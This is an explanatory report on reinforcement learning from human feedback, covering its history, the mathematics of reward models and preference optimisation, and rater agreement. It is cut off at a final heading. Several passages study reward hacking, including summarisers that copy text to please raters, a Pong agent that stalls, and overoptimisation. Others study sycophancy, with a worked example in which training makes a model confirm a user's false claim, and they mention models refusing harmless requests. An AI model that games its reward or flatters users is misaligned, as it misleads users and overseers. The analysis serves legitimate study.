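# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a general way to fine-tune AI models: quality of supervision, coverage of tasks and control of behaviour

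## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and where has it been used?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which output a person would choose, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second predicts people would choose. In 2017 researchers made the method work on simulated robots and Atari games. By 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic were using it to turn language models into general assistants. Developers still use it in 2026, but as one of several training stages, and sometimes with very little human feedback.

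In reinforcement learning, a program acts, gets a number (the reward) for what it did, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. There is no built-in score for how good a summary is or how tactful a letter is, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the reward from people's opinions.

### One prompt, three stages

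Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, laid out the pipeline in the form most later descriptions follow. They used it to build InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that carry out written instructions. One of their sample prompts is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home.

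Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. OpenAI used GPT-3. A base model's training text includes many stories, but the model hasn't been trained to respond to a request by writing one. When researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments. This is a plausible continuation, since one writing exercise may well follow another on a web page.

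Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this first. A rater (a person who writes or judges responses for training) writes a decent story about the bear. The model then learns to imitate this example and thousands like it, and afterwards it answers requests in roughly the right form.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes several bear stories, and a rater ranks them instead of writing one. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters four to nine responses at a time. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one, so a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. A reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number instead of text, learns from these pairs to give the higher number to the response the rater preferred. If training goes well, it also gives sensible scores to stories no rater has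 seen.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is now called the policy, the field's term for something that assigns probabilities to possible actions, which here are responses. The policy writes a bear story, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring stories more probable. A further term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. Nobody reads the stories at this stage. OpenAI ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) even when the policy had 175 billion.

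### From backflips to summaries

The first large demonstration involved simulated robots and game-playing agents, not language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained them by showing people two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which looked better. Most of the judges were contractors who were given a task description of a sentence or two and took three to five seconds per answer. With about 700 comparisons per task, the robots came close on eight tasks to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the simulator's true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents improved substantially on most of the seven games tested and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level.

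The results were more telling for behaviours that had no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Anyone can see which of two clips looks more like a backflip, even though a person cannot demonstrate one in that body and it is far from obvious how to write a formula over joint positions that rewards only backflips.

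The main argument for the method is that people can often recognise good work that they could not produce themselves and could not specify exactly enough for a program to check. Comparing outputs is also easier than scoring them. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent comparisons than absolute scores. When a partly overlapping team later tried rating text from 1 to 10, two good raters would use the scale differently, and the scores drifted as the model's outputs changed.

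In the same experiments, when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model learned about little besides clumsy early play. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the rallies went on forever. To address this, the researchers kept asking people for judgements as the policy changed.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) later applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3. The method needed little data to change style. They asked raters to pick the happiest, or the most vividly descriptive, of four continuations of a passage from a book. Raters preferred the text of a model tuned on 5,000 such choices to the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description.

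Summaries went less well. After 60,000 judgements the models had become what the researchers call "smart copiers". They lifted whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for posts on the forum Reddit and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred the models' summary to the human-written one for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, although they liked the first three sentences of the text, copied unchanged, slightly better still. The instructions told raters to punish inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is quick to verify. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that their raters had been measuring something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. The policy produced two million practice outputs against those 60,000 human judgements, so training applies whatever the reward model picks up from raters on a far larger scale.

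A coding error in the same project is a cruder example. It flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty that keeps the text natural. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so while the researchers slept, the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit summaries and put much of their effort into working with the raters. They trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room, checked their agreement with the researchers throughout and gathered 64,832 comparisons in large batches. Raters preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the original posters 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the advantage came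 from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their score by about five percentage points, but the best model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of comparisons.

The study also gives the clearest evidence on the two alternatives to human comparison. Training a model to imitate human summaries treats all departures from the example alike, so the model may be penalized no more for inventing a fact than for choosing a different synonym. Programmed measures do no better. ROUGE, a standard score based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, or chance level, on summaries from the feedback-trained model.

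There was also a first sign of transfer. The 6.7-billion-parameter model had no training on news, but raters judged its summaries of news articles almost as good as those from a model of the same size trained on exactly that task. This is transfer between fairly similar tasks, since both involve summarising, though news articles differ a good deal from Reddit posts.

### General instructions and dialogue

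InstructGPT was trained on many tasks instead of one. Most of the prompts for its reward model came from OpenAI's customers, who asked for stories, answers, ideas, rewritten paragraphs and much else. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for 33,000. Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

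This shows that doing what the person asked mattered more than model size for the kind of requests customers sent, not that the small model knew more.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the choice of tasks, since academic collections lean towards classification and short question answering, which programs can mark. Such tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

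RLHF looked like a general method because InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs, even though its training data was at least 96% English and contained little code. For example, it wrote the French story about a frog that GPT-3 had failed to write. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a hint that the model had generalised the idea of following instructions to areas that nobody had supervised. The evidence is thin, because it consists of a few examples with prompts chosen to illustrate the point, and the researchers did not count how often the model succeeded. They also report that the model often replied in English to instructions in another language, and that GPT-3 could do these tasks too if someone prompted it carefully. So GPT-3 already had at least part of the ability, and training seems to have made it easier to elicit.

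A month later Anthropic extended the approach to open conversation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn. In one set of chats they asked for help and chose the more helpful response, which gave about 118,000 comparisons. In another they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which gave about 44,000 more. The team did not train the model to imitate human demonstrations. For some weeks they retrained the reward model and the policy roughly weekly on new comparisons. Raters ended up preferring the model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advise caution with this figure.

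Their more durable finding is that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking out the harmless response, and the reverse was also true. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this for the reward model, and larger models did better than small ones. The policy was harder to get right, partly because raters in the harmful chats always steered towards the worse response. The data therefore contained many examples of bad behaviour and few of good answers to harmful requests.

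### Where RLHF stands in 2026

RLHF is now one of several methods used in post-training, the term for most of what developers do to a language model after its initial training on text. In AI feedback, a model supplies the preference labels or scores in place of a person. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as a common pattern, with the reward coming from preferences, written principles or a checker.

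Developers rarely publish a full recipe, so the open projects are the best place to look. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and intermediate versions of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, went through three stages after base training:

1. SFT on about 2.3 million prompts, with worked reasoning that other models had written.
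2. Preference tuning on up to 200,000 pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts the policy on the pairs directly and needs no separate reward model.
3. Reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat, with programs checking what they could and a language model judging the rest.

The second stage is the surprising one. No rater compared anything. For each prompt the team took a response from a strong model as the better one and a response from a much weaker model as the worse one. Further imitation of the strong model's responses had made Olmo worse, whereas the contrast between strong and weak still improved it. The scores of the smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, show how the gains fell across the stages:

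| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Strictly speaking, then, Olmo 3 Think had preference tuning and reinforcement learning but no RLHF. Other work still uses the name RLHF with less human involvement. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that ends with a stage called RLHF, although the recipe involved no new human annotation and the reward in that stage comes from a judge model. The team put the rewards that are hardest to game first, such as checked mathematics and code, and kept the preference reward for the end so that the policy would have less time to exploit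 it. The RLHF stage improved open-ended quality. The win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, but stayed below the 60.3% of the official release built on the same base model.

Other training recipes from 2026 vary in their use of RLHF. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a final stage that combines RLHF with automatic checks and measures of task success. The four stages in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) include no RLHF under that name. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, teams that train models for checkable reasoning or for work as agents often skip preference tuning. RLHF is now largely confined to the tasks for which the case for it was strongest from the start, those whose quality a person can recognise but a program cannot check.

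### Supervision, coverage and control

How general the method is depends on three questions, all of which arose early with InstructGPT. One is the quality of supervision, meaning whether raters' judgements capture what people want and what happens when raters make mistakes. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspected this was because they had told raters to reward modesty about uncertain claims.

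Coverage concerns how far training carries over to prompts and situations it did not include. Results on French and code prompts were encouraging. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and offered theories, probably because few training prompts had contained a false premise.

Control means how precisely developers and users can set the fine-tuned model's behaviour. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. This difference disappeared without the instruction, and InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be toxic.

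## How does a reward change what a model says?

Training on a reward makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. RLHF has a standard formula for how far the probabilities should move, which is simple enough to work out on a calculator when there are only three possible responses.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response to a prompt has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

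P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that one beats the other. If the scores are equal, each response wins half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual loss for fitting a reward model to preference pairs. For each pair it is

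−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss as small as possible. (All logarithms here are natural ones.) If the reward model puts the preferred response 2 points ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it puts the rejected response 2 points ahead, the loss is 2.13.

How much raters disagree determines the size of the gaps between scores. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, the average loss is smallest when A scores about 1 point more than B. If all 100 prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the data put no upper limit on the gap.

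The absolute level of the scores has no meaning. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy training should reach. If a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 1, that therefore doesn't show that the first response is better.

The reward model is an estimate fitted to a limited number of comparisons. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a reward model can give wrong scores to inputs outside its training data. The formula is also open to doubt because it assumes a single scale of quality behind all the choices, which is hard to defend when the choices come from many different people.

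### The objective and its solution

The reinforcement learning stage weighs the policy's score against the KL penalty. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π(y) for the probability under the policy in training. For each prompt, the objective to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. A response that has become three times as probable contributes log 3, or about 1.1. The weight β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised, so a small β allows a large change.

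According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

If the policy could take any probabilities at all, the best choice would be

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by the total Z so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

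The proof takes a few lines. The penalised reward of a response is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Put this in place of r(y), and π₀ cancels:

penalised reward of y = β log Z − β log(π(y)/π*(y))

Averaged over the policy's responses, the objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

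At the optimum, every response must have the same penalised reward. If one response had a higher penalised reward than another, shifting a little probability towards it would raise the average.

In this report, β is always the weight on the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for the inverse of this weight, so the relationship is reversed in its formulas.

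### A worked example

Suppose a user is fairly sure of the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and asks the model to confirm it. The model could correct the user plainly, correct them politely after granting that many people believe this, or tell them they are right. The reward model has learned from raters who like agreement, so it gives the wrong answer the highest score.

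| Response | Reward | Starting probability | Ideal at β = 1 | Ideal at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Polite correction | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Agreeable wrong answer | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(2) = 7.39. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to Z = 2.79. Dividing each by 2.79 gives the probabilities in the table. Optimisation that worked as intended has raised the probability that the model misleads the user from one in five to more than half.

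A policy that always gave the top-scoring answer would earn a reward of 2, but at β = 1, subtracting its KL divergence of log(1/0.2) = 1.61 would leave 0.39. The starting model does better, with an average reward of 0.70 and no penalty. The ideal policy reaches 1.03.

Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. β is therefore a poor measure of how hard a developer has optimised unless the scale of the rewards is also known.

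The polite correction first gains probability and then loses it as optimisation gets stronger. Its reward of 1 is above the starting average of 0.70, so its probability rises under weak optimisation, and it is 0.31 at β = 10. Below a β of about 1.09, its probability falls under its starting value, because the agreeable answer grows faster and takes probability from both corrections. Light training on this reward would therefore make the model more polite and a little more misleading, while heavier training on the same reward would make it mostly misleading.

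### When a trait becomes more common

Shapira and colleagues derive a general rule from the formula. Let g be any trait that one can measure in a response, for instance its length, or whether it agrees with the user (1 if yes, 0 if no). Then

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance under the starting model: the average of the product minus the product of the averages. A trait becomes more common exactly when, among the responses the starting model already gives, it is positively correlated with the exponential weight.

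In the example, let g be 1 for the agreeable answer and 0 for the corrections. At β = 1, the average of g times the weight is 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. The average of g is 0.2 and the average weight is 2.79, so the product of the averages is 0.56. The covariance is the difference, 0.92. Dividing it by the average weight gives 0.33, which is the rise from 0.20 to 0.53 in the table.

Training reinforces traits that tend to occur in high-scoring responses, even if nobody meant to reward them. If raters care about accuracy, and accurate responses to some prompt happen to be long, then training makes responses longer as well as more accurate.

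For weak optimisation the rule is simpler, because exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Whether a trait spreads then depends on its covariance with the reward itself, so a yes-or-no trait spreads if responses that have it score higher on average than responses that lack it. Under strong optimisation the average is a poor guide, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few extreme scores. If the example also included a garbled response with a starting probability of one in a thousand, and the reward model mistakenly gave it a score of 10, the ideal policy at β = 1 would produce it 89% of the time. This is an extreme case of overoptimisation, in which the score rises while quality falls.

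Shapira and colleagues show that the change in how often a model shows a yes-or-no trait is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the trait's starting frequency, so a reward has almost no effect on a trait that the starting model almost always or almost never shows. If the agreeable answer had begun at one in a thousand instead of one in five, then at β = 1 it would have risen only to about 4.5 in a thousand. A response that starts at exactly zero stays at zero, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether RLHF can add abilities or only bring out existing ones.

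### Three ways to approach the ideal

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible responses just 20 tokens long.

**Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)**, the standard algorithm in early RLHF, works by trial and error. It adjusts each response's score by subtracting β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), that response's share of the KL penalty. A separate network, the critic, predicts the adjusted score as the response is written. PPO makes tokens more probable if they led to a higher score than predicted, and less probable if they led to a lower one. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability much further once it has moved a set fraction away from its value when the policy wrote the sample.

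PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the critic. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that much of PPO's complexity addresses problems that RLHF doesn't have. Researchers designed PPO for agents that start from random behaviour and whose performance can easily be ruined by one bad update, whereas a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their experiments, PPO's clipping, which limits how much each update changes the policy, took effect less than 5% of the time, and turning it off made no meaningful difference. REINFORCE, a much older and simpler algorithm, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and the dataset.

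Their preferred variant, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. The difference is the response's advantage. Suppose the policy writes each of the three Great Wall responses once. The plain correction scores 0 against an average of 1.5 for the other two, so the update pushes it down with a strength of 1.5. The polite correction scores 1 against an average of 1, so the update does not push it either way. The agreeable answer scores 2 against an average of 0.5, so the update pushes it up with a strength of 1.5. As the policy drifts from the starting model, the KL penalty shrinks these advantages, and at the ideal policy they would all be zero.

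Shapira and colleagues note that PPO is designed to approximate the formula, and should come close if training runs nearly to convergence and the network is flexible enough. Developers often stop well before convergence. The garbled response from the previous section would hardly ever appear in a short run, and an algorithm cannot reinforce a response that the policy never produces.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** can do without a reward model because, as Rafailov and colleagues realised, the formula also works backwards: r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. All responses to a prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference. The loss for a preference pair becomes

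−log σ(β log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

which a developer can minimise on a fixed set of pairs, much as in supervised fine-tuning. The example shows why it works. At β = 1 the ideal policy multiplies the probability of the agreeable answer by 2.65, whose logarithm is 0.97. For the plain correction the logarithm is −1.03. The gap is 2, exactly the gap between their rewards. Anyone who has the starting model and the ideal policy can read the reward differences off the probabilities.

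Each DPO update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

**Best-of-N** does not change the model's weights. The starting model writes N responses, and the user sees the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that a response wins with probability exactly F^N − G^N, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than this response, and G is the chance that the draw scores strictly lower.

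With N = 4, the plain correction wins only if all four draws are plain corrections, which happens with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.06. The agreeable answer wins unless all four draws are corrections, plain or polite, so its probability is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. The polite correction wins with the remaining probability of 0.35. Four draws therefore produce the agreeable answer about as often as the ideal policy does at β = 1.

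Best-of-N and the exponential formula respond differently to extreme scores, because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. If the agreeable answer scored 200 instead of 2, best-of-4 would pick it just as often, while the exponential formula would choose it almost every time. The garbled response that was mistakenly scored 10 would appear among four draws in only 0.4% of cases. Shapira and colleagues prove a counterpart of their covariance rule for best-of-N, with a power of the response's rank in place of the exponential. When they tested the prediction on reward models, raising N increased agreement with the user's mistake where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and reduced it where corrections scored higher.

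Beirami and colleagues also corrected a formula that researchers had long used to compare best-of-N with RLHF. The formula gives the KL divergence from the starting model as log N − (N − 1)/N, but they prove that this is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value when each response is very improbable, as with long texts, and N is not too large. For short answers it can be far off. In the example, the true value at N = 4 is 0.56, while the formula gives 0.64. As N grows, the true value levels off at 1.61, while the formula's value rises without limit.

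### What a model's own samples add

PPO and RLOO train on responses that the policy has just generated, while DPO in its basic form trains on a dataset collected earlier. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both approaches produce the same policy under the strong assumptions that optimisation is perfect and that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of preferences. They also argue that scoring fresh samples with the reward model can't add information about what people prefer, because the reward model was trained only on the comparisons.

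In practice, fresh samples still help. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO with models of up to 6 billion parameters, but Ahmadian and colleagues later got better results from RLOO than from either. Such comparisons change both the algorithm and the data. Swamy and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by using DPO throughout. For the online version, they drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the original comparisons, and trained on the best and the worst. With the same settings and number of updates, this clearly beat DPO on the original pairs, as judged by GPT-4o. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

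The researchers considered several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which suggests that extra samples don't merely make the optimisation easier. Weaker regularisation in the offline method couldn't fully explain the result either, since both versions used the same regulariser. The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can then learn to judge well from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn to write well, and reinforcement learning only has to search for policies that do well by that judge. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking the best of N summaries. The tests supported this hypothesis on one task, and it gives no reason to expect the same advantage where judging is as hard as writing.

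DPO and PPO also differ in how they treat responses missing from the data. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that learning from a fixed dataset offers no way to explore behaviour that is missing from it. Suppose the only pairs about the Great Wall compare the plain correction with the polite one. DPO then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of these two, but its loss does not constrain the probability of the agreeable answer, which can go up or down as a side effect. Under PPO, the policy will eventually write the agreeable answer and get a score for it. Whether this is an improvement depends on the score, which the reward model has to extrapolate because its training data contain no comparisons involving such a response.

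Training on fresh samples also preserves more of what the model could already do. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in language models and robot models, and found that at similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Many different policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one near the start because it can only strengthen responses that the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning may pull the model towards text it would never have written.

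*Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the effect to the samples rather than to the KL penalty, the more obvious explanation. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training examples at every pass through the data. Examples written only once, by the starting model, were not enough to achieve this. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), classes both findings as implicit regularisation, a restraint that comes from how the training works rather than from any term in the objective.

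### One set of weights for every prompt

The ideal formula treats each prompt separately, so it could triple the rate of agreement about the Great Wall and leave every other answer unchanged. A real model can't do this. The same weights produce all its answers, so an update that changes one answer changes others too.

How much it changes them has an approximate formula, due to Ren and Sutherland. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, uses it to estimate how training on one prompt affects another. Reduced to its essentials, the formula is

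change on the other prompt ≈ learning rate × push on the training prompt × similarity

The similarity measures how far the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way. Take every weight in the model, ask how a tiny increase in it would alter each of the two answers, multiply the two effects and add up the products. If the sum is large and positive, the second answer moves along with the first. With a sum near zero it stays put, and with a negative one it moves the opposite way. (The full version uses matrices, because it follows every token in the vocabulary at once.)

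This is how RLHF can improve answers to prompts that no rater saw. If raters reward clear explanations of tax rules, and the model uses many of the same weights to explain chemistry, its chemistry explanations should change as well. Flaws can spread in the same way. Rewarding "you're right" in reply to the Great Wall prompt may make the model more likely to say it to someone who has just shared a faulty proof.

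Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, extended the analysis to reinforcement learning and split the similarity into two parts. One is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two texts just before it picks the next token. These representations are surprisingly alike even for unrelated samples, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one small model and 0.66 in another (1 means pointing in the same direction and 0 means unrelated). As long as the similarities are not negative, this part of an update favours the rewarded token more than any other in every context, whether or not the token fits there. Tomihari sees this as an explanation for a common side effect of reinforcement learning, that models become more confident and their outputs less varied.

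The other part depends on how the representations would shift, and it can differ between contexts. A model must therefore learn mainly from this part when to use a phrase, as opposed to using it more often everywhere.

The KL penalty protects only indirectly against unwanted transfer. Training computes it on the prompts in the training set, so it does not directly penalise drift on any other prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues' result suggests that limiting drift on training prompts still helps on other prompts, but it concerns the average loss of earlier abilities. A model can keep those abilities while its manner changes on some topic that nobody checked.

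In most cases developers find out how far a change has spread by training the model and testing it, because the transfer is hard to calculate in advance. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports Ren and Sutherland's observation that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, so an early measurement might remain useful for a while. But the formula covers a single small step, while RLHF takes many, each on a batch of different prompts whose effects add up or cancel out. The calculation is also so demanding that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* restricts it to the first token of the response and still needs an approximation to fit it into memory. Nor can a person guess the similarity between two prompts by reading them, since it depends on the model's weights and not on whether the topics look alike.

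## Do raters' choices measure what people want?

The Bradley–Terry model turns a 73–27 split between raters into a score gap of about 1, whatever caused the split. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response spends 356 words on factors to consider, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Raters comparing these responses might disagree because one of them misread a line or clicked the wrong button. Careful raters might also disagree because one wants a full explanation and the other wants a quick answer. Even if they want the same thing, one might take "more helpful" to mean more informative while the other takes it to mean easier to act on. A rater with no view might pick a response only because the form requires it.

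Adding raters reduces the effect of careless mistakes, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If raters want different things, adding more of them only gives a more precise average, which may suit nobody. If they interpret a word in the instructions differently, someone has to rewrite the instructions. If they have no preference, their labels contain no information about what people want.

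### How often raters agree

Most studies report agreement as a coefficient (Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or an intraclass correlation) that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and around 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The coefficients differ in detail, so small differences between studies mean little.

Agreement between raters is low for ordinary chat responses. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. Alpha was 0.25, and the new raters chose the same response as the original rater 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues had reported 63% agreement with their own raters. Zhang and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, and 0.39 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset.

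Agreement appears far higher in a later NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.89, but only after removing much of the disagreement. Three to five raters judged each pair. The team kept the three judgements closest to each other, then dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. This would raise agreement even among raters who chose at random, because if five people flip coins to choose between two responses, at least three of them will make the same choice.

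Raters tend to agree more when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people who judged whether a response broke one particular rule agreed 89% of the time (kappa 0.76), though over only 90 comparisons. Agreement also varied by question when raters in *Rating the Raters* (2026) answered several questions about the same set of comments, with alpha ranging from 0.81 for a question about respect to 0.54 for one about status.

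Expert raters do not always agree on what makes a good response. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score 360 AI responses to mental-health questions on eight qualities. Their agreement was low, with intraclass correlations between 0.09 and 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want a clear answer. The disagreement was systematic, since their average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale and each psychiatrist could explain their scores by a coherent clinical philosophy.

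Experts agree more when they describe a response than when they choose between responses. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts reached a kappa of 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem. When eight experts in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) said which therapy-style reply they preferred, kappa never rose above about 0.12. The two studies used different material, but *JudgeProfile* (2026) found a similar pattern within one group of seven raters, who compared 23 pairs. Agreement on overall preference was 0.40 for the most divisive pair, while agreement on specific attributes never fell below 0.58. The researchers picked most of the pairs because AI judges disagreed about them, so the study can't show how common the pattern is.

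Averages are much steadier than individual choices. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI responses, split its human judgements into random halves and got almost the same overall preferences from each, with a reliability of about 0.97. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions. On most scales, the reliability of an individual expert's ratings was only 0.20 to 0.26, while that of the panel average was 0.79 to 0.84. On one scale, which concerned client resistance, the figures were only 0.03 and 0.30. The experts noted that the simulated clients rarely showed resistance, so they had little to judge. An average can also be steady when a population is evenly and permanently divided.

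### The same rater, three days later

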